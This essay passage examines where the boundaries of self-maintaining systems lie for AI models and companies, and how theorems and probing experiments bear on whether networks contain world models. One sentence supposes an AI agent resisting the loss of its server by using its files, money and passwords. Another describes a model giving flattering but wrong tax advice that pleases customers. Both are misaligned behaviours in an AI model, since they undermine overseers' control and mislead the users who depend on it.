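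*Hybrid Life* (2022) describes a different proposal, by Krakauer and colleagues, to find individuals by maximising how well a system's past predicts its own future. Across a collection of different weights files stored on a disk, each file's contents today perfectly predict its contents tomorrow, so this measure would rate the files very highly. A second version counts only how much the system's past improves on a prediction made from the environment alone. A file would then score zero if the environment included a backup of it, and deleting the backup would raise its score.

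These measures can still identify a bad candidate. Swapping the weights files on two otherwise identical disks would not make either disk fail sooner, so by any of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures, the file's survival over a day does not depend on information about the world. The search is less useful for deciding between a data centre and a company, which both need information but on different timescales.

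### What the observer has to choose

Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. Agent and environment have almost symmetrical roles in the mathematics, so calling one of them the agent is the observer's choice about how to view the pair.

The last of these choices is the least obvious. An observer who considers only a thermostat's regular cycle between 21 and 23 degrees will interpret its "on" state as a belief that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees. An observer who also considers the mornings when the room starts at 19 degrees and warms up will interpret the same state as a belief that the room is somewhere from 19 to 22 degrees. Both interpretations of the same thermostat in the same room satisfy the theorem.

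Virgo and colleagues deny that such choices are arbitrary, because an interpretation works only if the system's behaviour has the right pattern, and the pattern is real. They also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible division, goal and method together, or score them and prefer the best, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose. A third way is to argue from biology that some choices are more basic than others, as enactive theorists do when they give metabolic self-maintenance priority over any other goal an observer might assign.

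The enactive argument has force for a bacterium, because it makes its own membrane and dies if it stops. An observer who ignored the membrane and grouped half the cell with some nearby water would find it much harder to explain what happened next. The different methods also give largely the same boundary for a bacterium. Its membrane is a plausible Markov blanket, it contains the parts that maintain one another, and scrambling what the cell senses about food would shorten its life. In an AI company these criteria give different boundaries, since the cooling loop, the repair staff and the income all have different edges. If metabolism is essential, none of the four candidates qualifies, and if it isn't, the enactive argument no longer singles out one of them.

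A choice can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. A mapmaker may draw contour lines every 10 metres for walkers or every 100 metres for pilots, but neither choice changes the mountain's shape. An engineer who wants to know what will survive a power cut has good reason to draw the boundary around a data centre, while a lender who wants to know whether Anthropic can repay a loan should draw it around the company. Someone worried that an AI agent might resist losing its server would look at the agent's files, money and passwords. Each of them can still be wrong about how the chosen system maintains itself.

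People may choose the boundary to get the answer they want. Someone who hopes to show that a language model has a stake in survival could put the boundary around the company when discussing income and around the model when discussing knowledge. Stating the boundary, the timescale and the standard of upkeep before looking at the evidence would prevent most of this.

### What would people still disagree about?

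If everyone had complete records of Anthropic's chips, repairs, payments and decisions, they could agree on how much of the repair bill customers paid, how often outside technicians replaced parts, and whether revenue fell when the company withdrew a model. Anyone who had thought that a running instance repaired its own hardware would have to abandon that belief.

People could still disagree about whether a newer Claude continues an older one or replaces it, which affects whether "the model" survived. Some would require a self-maintaining system to do most of its own repairs, and others would accept one that only pays for them. More records wouldn't settle which standard to use, but people could agree to use a different word for each. The dispute over whether Markov blankets are real would also continue, since two people can make identical predictions from a blanket and disagree about whether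 it exists. That dispute matters less here because neither answer would change what any candidate does to maintain itself.

Other disagreements would come from missing evidence, even if they look philosophical. Whether a gas plant belongs inside the company's boundary depends partly on whether it could find another customer, and we can't learn that from the records of a plant that never lost its customer. The same goes for whether a cloud company would preserve Claude's weights if Anthropic couldn't pay. Enactive closure and the scrambling test both depend on what would happen if a connection broke, so bankruptcies, lost contracts and supply failures would be more useful evidence than years of normal operation.

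## If the larger system needs a model, must it be in the network's weights?

Suppose an observer decides that the company is the self-maintaining system, and one of the arguments shows that the company must have a model of its market. It doesn't follow that the neural network contains that model. Similarly, a ship needs some means of navigation to reach the right port across an ocean, but the engine doesn't provide it.

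Control theory offers an exact example. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, studies systems that adapt, meaning that their output returns to normal under any outside signal of a certain type. He proves that, under some technical conditions, such a system must contain a subsystem able to generate every signal of that type. One condition is that the output reacts at first when the signal changes. Otherwise, a system whose output never changes would count as adapting to everything. For constant signals, the subsystem is typically an integrator, which adds up past errors and holds its total steady once the error reaches zero.

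His example is a bacterium that adapts to a steady concentration of a chemical. The equations track two quantities, the receptors with the chemical attached and the receptors without it. The integrator is their total, rather than either one alone, because the total changes at a rate equal to the error, the gap between the receptors' activity and its normal level. So the bacterium contains a model of the signal, in a thin sense of "model", but a biologist who examined only the occupied receptors would not find it. The theorem guarantees that the subsystem appears when the system is described with suitable variables, but those variables needn't correspond to separate physical parts.

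A company could do the same thing with its prices. Suppose it raises them slightly after each month when profit is below a target and lowers them slightly after each month when profit is above it. Its prices will eventually compensate for its electricity costs, whatever level those costs settle at. The price list is then the integrator, and the language model the company sells may have learned nothing about the cost of electricity.

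### A worked example

One way to find out whether a part matters is to apply the scrambling test to that part alone. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A company sells a language model that writes software. Over the coming year, its customers will use one of two equally likely programming tools, A or B. The model's weights match the tool customers will use. The company's viability, meaning its probability of surviving the year, is 0.9 if the weights match that tool and 0.3 if they don't.

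Suppose there are many copies of this company, half with customers who use A and half with customers who use B. We scramble the weights by shuffling the weights files among the companies and leaving everything else as it was. Half the companies now have the wrong weights, so the average chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The company rents a data centre and has paid for the year in advance. The data centre has a 0.99 chance of still running at the end of the year, whichever tool the customers use. A stored copy of the weights has a 0.999 chance of remaining readable.

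| Whose survival | Weights match the market | Weights scrambled | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prepaid data centre | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Stored weights file | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |

The same bit of information is in the same file in all three rows. It helps the company survive, but not the building or the file that contains it. Inferring "the model needs this information" from "the company needs this information" changes the boundary of the system halfway through the argument.

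This procedure extends Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original test, which scrambles a whole system against its environment. They suggest that future work might measure how information shared between a system's own parts affects its survival, which is related to this procedure but not the same. If w stands for the weights, r for the rest of the company and y for the market, scrambling the weights turns the starting distribution p(w, r, y) into p(w)p(r, y). That breaks the match between the weights and the market, but also any match between the weights and the rest of the company. If the company's user manual describes tool A and the shuffled weights suit tool B, some of the damage may come from the mismatch with the manual.

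The results change over a longer period. Suppose the data centre has the same 0.99 chance of getting through its own hazards in the second year, but it closes if the company failed in the first. Its chance of running for two years is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.882, with intact weights and 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.588, with scrambled weights. What the weights encode about programming tools now greatly affects the data centre's chance of staying open, although its pumps and fans work exactly as before.

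The weights matter much less to the building's survival if computing power is scarce. Suppose the data centre has a 0.8 chance of finding a new tenant when the company fails. Its chance of having a tenant in the second year is then 0.98 with matching weights and 0.92 with scrambled ones. Scrambling the weights lowers the building's chance of survival only from 0.960 to 0.902, a fifth of the previous loss. The building's dependence on the weights varies with the rental market, just as the gas plant's place inside the company's boundary did.

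Suppose the company's staff also know which tool customers will use, and always correct the model's mistakes before customers see them. If we ignore the extra work, scrambling the weights then leaves the company's chance of survival at 0.9. The company still needs to know its market, and the unscrambled weights still match that market, but the staff's knowledge is what keeps the company going. Scrambling their knowledge instead would make them replace half of the right answers with wrong ones, and the chance of survival would fall to 0.6.

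The company can also depend on information without depending on any one copy of it, in which case testing one part at a time finds no dependence. Suppose the company runs a cheap trial whenever the staff and the model disagree, and the trial shows which is right. Scrambling only the weights or only the staff's knowledge then does no harm. But scrambling both together, so that they still agree with each other but match the market only half the time, lowers survival to 0.6.

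Real companies probably look more like this last case than the first. They have sales figures, customer complaints and older versions of the model to go back to. If a company's new model suited the wrong tool, the company would be unlikely to keep selling it unchanged for a year.

### Are frozen weights a rule or a state?

Virgo and colleagues' theorem may seem to offer a way around this, because it gives every good regulator a model of its environment. But the theorem attaches beliefs to the states that an agent passes through, and a deployed model's weights don't change. In their description, a readout function r picks the agent's action a from its state x, and an update function u picks its next state from x and the sensor reading s:

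a = r(x) and x′ = u(x, s)

The belief map assigns beliefs to each state x, but nothing to r or u.

For a running instance, x is the conversation so far plus the cache the software has computed from it, and s is the user's next piece of text. The weights determine both functions and stay fixed. They are therefore part of the rule by which beliefs change, and only the context can have beliefs in the theorem's sense.

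For example, a user might mention that she is in Lima and, an hour later, that she has flown to Cusco. The context changes, and an observer can interpret the change as the instance updating its belief about where she is. But the instance would name Lima as the capital of Peru both before and after her flight, because that knowledge is part of how it responds to any context. If an observer treats the frozen weights as the whole agent, the agent has only one state and its belief never changes, so its model is trivial.

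None of this shows that the weights lack knowledge of Peru, only that this theorem can't establish it.

Over months the weights do change, because the company retrains or replaces them. For the company, they are part of its state, along with its staff and contracts, and the rule is whatever procedure it follows to get from disappointing sales to a new model. If the company would have released different weights for customers who used tool B, an observer can reasonably interpret its release of weights suited to tool A as a belief that customers use tool A. The same weights can therefore be a rule for a conversation and part of the state of a company, much as Montévil and Mossio's constraints are constraints only on a given time scale.

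Even then, the belief belongs to the company's complete state. Suppose the company can respond to its market in two ways, by changing the weights or by adding a page of instructions that makes the model write for the other tool. If it always makes one adjustment or the other in time, only four combinations occur:

| Weights in use | Extra instructions | What customers use |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to A | No | A |
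| Suited to A | Yes | B |
| Suited to B | No | B |
| Suited to B | Yes | A |

Anyone who knows both the weights and the instructions can tell which tool customers use. Someone who knows only the weights, or only whether there are extra instructions, can't rule out either tool. By Virgo and colleagues' definition, the company's belief is as precise as it could be, yet neither the weights nor the instructions alone carry any of it.

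### Which representations could affect revenue?

Even if the weights matter to a company's survival and nobody corrects the mistakes they cause, a large network has learned far more than the company depends on. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a system with 1,001 bits of information about its environment, only one of which, the location of food, affects its survival.

*The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a similar result for simulated foragers. Adding noise to a forager's senses did not affect its survival until the noise passed a threshold, after which survival fell steadily. Some of the accurate information the forager sensed about its surroundings therefore did not help it survive.

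A representation affects revenue directly only if a customer asks for something that uses it, a mistake in it changes the answer, and the customer notices and spends less as a result. A coding model's representation of how a popular software library handles dates probably meets all these conditions. Programmers rely on it constantly, an error makes their programs fail within minutes, and they can switch to a competitor the same day. A representation of the dates of the abbots of a small medieval monastery probably meets none of them, since hardly anyone asks and those who do may be unable to check. A representation of French grammar is worth as much to the company as the revenue from its French-speaking customers.

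Revenue also doesn't depend on accuracy alone. If customers prefer confident and flattering answers, the company benefits from whatever the network has learned about their preferences. Someone who gets pleasant but wrong tax advice may keep paying for the service until the tax office tells him about the error. In that case the company benefits from information about the customer, even though the conversation was about tax.

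Other representations could protect a company without earning it money. A model that recognises and refuses a disguised request for help making a nerve agent may save its developer from a ban or a ruinous lawsuit. Damage to that representation might not affect sales until a disaster happened.

A full test would damage one representation at a time in a model that customers are using, then measure the effect on the company. No company is likely to allow this. Companies run a similar test when they give two versions of a model to different groups of customers and compare the results, but the versions usually differ in many ways at once.

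### A world model without survival

One can also argue from a network's competence, without mentioning survival, that it contains a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities that govern what happens next never change. The agent is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

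A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its probability of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could reach.

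By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates P̂ of the true probabilities P that a given action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can query a competent agent can work out such estimates from its choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of leading to a certain state, and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps. The estimate of that probability is then within about 0.11 of the true value. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.01, the agent would have to be equally good at goals of about 5,600 steps.

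The proof makes the agent choose between bets. For example, a door might open on 70% of pushes, and the agent must achieve one of two goals over ten pushes: at most r openings, or more than r. Its first action commits it to one of them. The chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is six and "at most r" when r is seven. An observer who sees it switch at seven can infer that the probability is roughly 0.7 without looking inside the agent. A less than perfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the error grows with δ.

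Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful estimate from an agent that is perfect at immediate goals but has no ability beyond them. An agent trying to make a door open on this push can pick the action with the best chance without knowing what that chance is.

They also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's main assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The estimates still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents became good on average at longer goals.

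The conclusion is about the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in response to every goal and history. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The policy also belongs to whatever chooses the actions, which may include more than the network. If an agent passes the test with a search engine and a folder of notes, some of its world model may be in the notes. But it is easy to test the network again without either. If it still does well, whatever it knows beyond the contents of its context must come from its weights.

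This is a big advantage over the arguments from self-maintenance. The observer still draws a boundary, but only to decide what to test, and who pays for the electricity doesn't matter. Richens and colleagues mention survival only once, to say that an animal might need this kind of competence if its first failure could kill it. A company's need for income can similarly explain why it trains a competent model, but the theorem requires only that the model be competent.

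### How far does the theorem apply to real models?

Language models don't satisfy the assumptions exactly. They usually choose their words partly at random and see only a little of the world they act on. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both conditions, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also reduces what the agent must be able to do. In one version, the agent needs to handle only goals that offer two alternatives, and the number of these grows far more slowly with depth than the number of goals covered by Richens and colleagues' definition.

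The extension to hidden states implies, oddly, that a nearly optimal agent must encode the true probabilities even if every state of the world looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it needn't encode anything about the underlying world. His proof also gives the agent unlimited time to wander at random, and he warns that the result may fail if the agent has to be quick.

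Customers set both kinds of goal. They might ask a coding agent to make a list of visible tests pass, which is a result the agent can observe, or to write software that will work in a hospital, which is a goal about the world. Reliable success at the second kind of request is much better evidence of a world model.

A more basic problem is that no imperfect agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose each action from only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, some goal is long enough that the agent fails more often than that. The researchers therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition.

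This needs less competence and gives a tighter bound. For the same fifty-fifty transition, depth and failure rate, the error is at most about 0.04 instead of 0.11. But the procedure requires someone to know the true probability in advance, so it can confirm that an agent's knowledge is right but can't be used to learn anything new about the world from the agent.

The agent's model may be completely wrong about transitions that don't pass. Lu and colleagues note that an online task often depends on one crucial step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and that errors about other parts of the site make no difference. A shopping agent could earn good money with false expectations about every page it never needs. Competence and income are each evidence only about the representations they depend on.

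### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also search a network's activations directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small program that learns to predict a feature of the world from a weighted sum of the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels. A network may also carry information that it doesn't use, so researchers remove or alter the pattern that carries it and see whether the output changes.

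The best-known case is a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts how researchers used probes to reconstruct the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, without changing the written record, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. This is strong evidence that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but the network was small and trained on only one game.

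Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested general-purpose language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and print a letter at each move. A reader who knows the rules of a hidden Markov model can't see its current state, but can update the probability of each state as letters appear. These probabilities together are called the belief state.

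Suppose a source has two states that never change, and prints F 90% of the time in the first and 20% of the time in the second. A reader who starts out thinking the two states equally likely should give the first state a probability of about 0.82 after one F and 0.95 after two. Balcells and colleagues used harder sources, whose states changed along the way. In three of the four families of sources, the belief state contained more than the odds for the next letter, so they could distinguish a network that tracked the hidden state from one that only predicted well.

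The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters with no explanation. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, probes could read the correct belief state from the activations. The best fit for each combination of model and source was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on shuffled belief states recovered almost nothing. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, but inserting the correct belief left them about as good as before.

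This result doesn't show that language models track every hidden process, because Balcells and colleagues selected 40 sources that the models could already predict well. On half the sources in two of the four families, the smallest model did no better than a method that uses only the last letter.

Still, the experiment fits the distinction between rules and states well. The weights stayed frozen, and the researchers had invented 30 of the 40 sources for the study, so the models had almost certainly never seen those 30 in training. The beliefs about these sources were in the activations, which changed with every letter, while the weights supplied the method for updating those beliefs. The models also gained nothing by predicting well, since they would have received the same electricity if they had predicted badly.

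*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a variable in normal-looking prose, which is closer to ordinary language than strings of Fs and Qs. Jerpelea had a language model write about 100 million tokens of text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About once every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a much smaller network on the text alone.

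Probes of the small network identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing process and about one in eight for guessing. The fit to the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate, at 0.49. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the first network's fit came from recognising the current direction and little from knowing which was likely to come next. The first network had still learned something about the ring, since its internal patterns for the eight directions fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, which was not the case for the second network.

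The two studies offset some of each other's weaknesses, since one used full-sized language models on artificial strings and the other used a small network on realistic prose. Together with the Othello work, they make it hard to argue that networks trained on text learn only which words tend to follow which.

Such models can still be patchy. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarises evidence that language models represent game boards and geographical coordinates, but reports that they lose track of changing situations and fail when a problem's structure changes. The failures it cites date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much better at long tasks. Lu and colleagues' results still give a reason to expect some gaps, because an agent can do well without an accurate model of everything.

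### What made the representations?

If the arguments from survival don't account for these representations in the network, the obvious explanation is training. A network that has to predict the next move in a game does better if it tracks the board, and the training program keeps adjustments that improve the network's predictions. The program would do the same for a government laboratory with no customers or a company about to go bankrupt.

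Training may also help explain what the representations are about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss an older theory, teleosemantics, which is based on a trait's history instead of its present effect on survival. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in the past, and frogs that ate flies did better. According to the theory, this history is why the spot in the frog's vision means "fly". Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the theory for their own purposes, partly because it covers only things that natural selection has shaped and partly because they want a definition that ignores a system's past.

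Neither objection is serious for a neural network if training counts as a form of selection. Developers know how their training program worked and can keep a record of what it did. On this kind of historical account, a pattern in the weights could represent Paris because training kept it for helping to predict text about Paris. The pattern would still represent Paris if the weights sat unused on a disk long after the company that trained them had closed.
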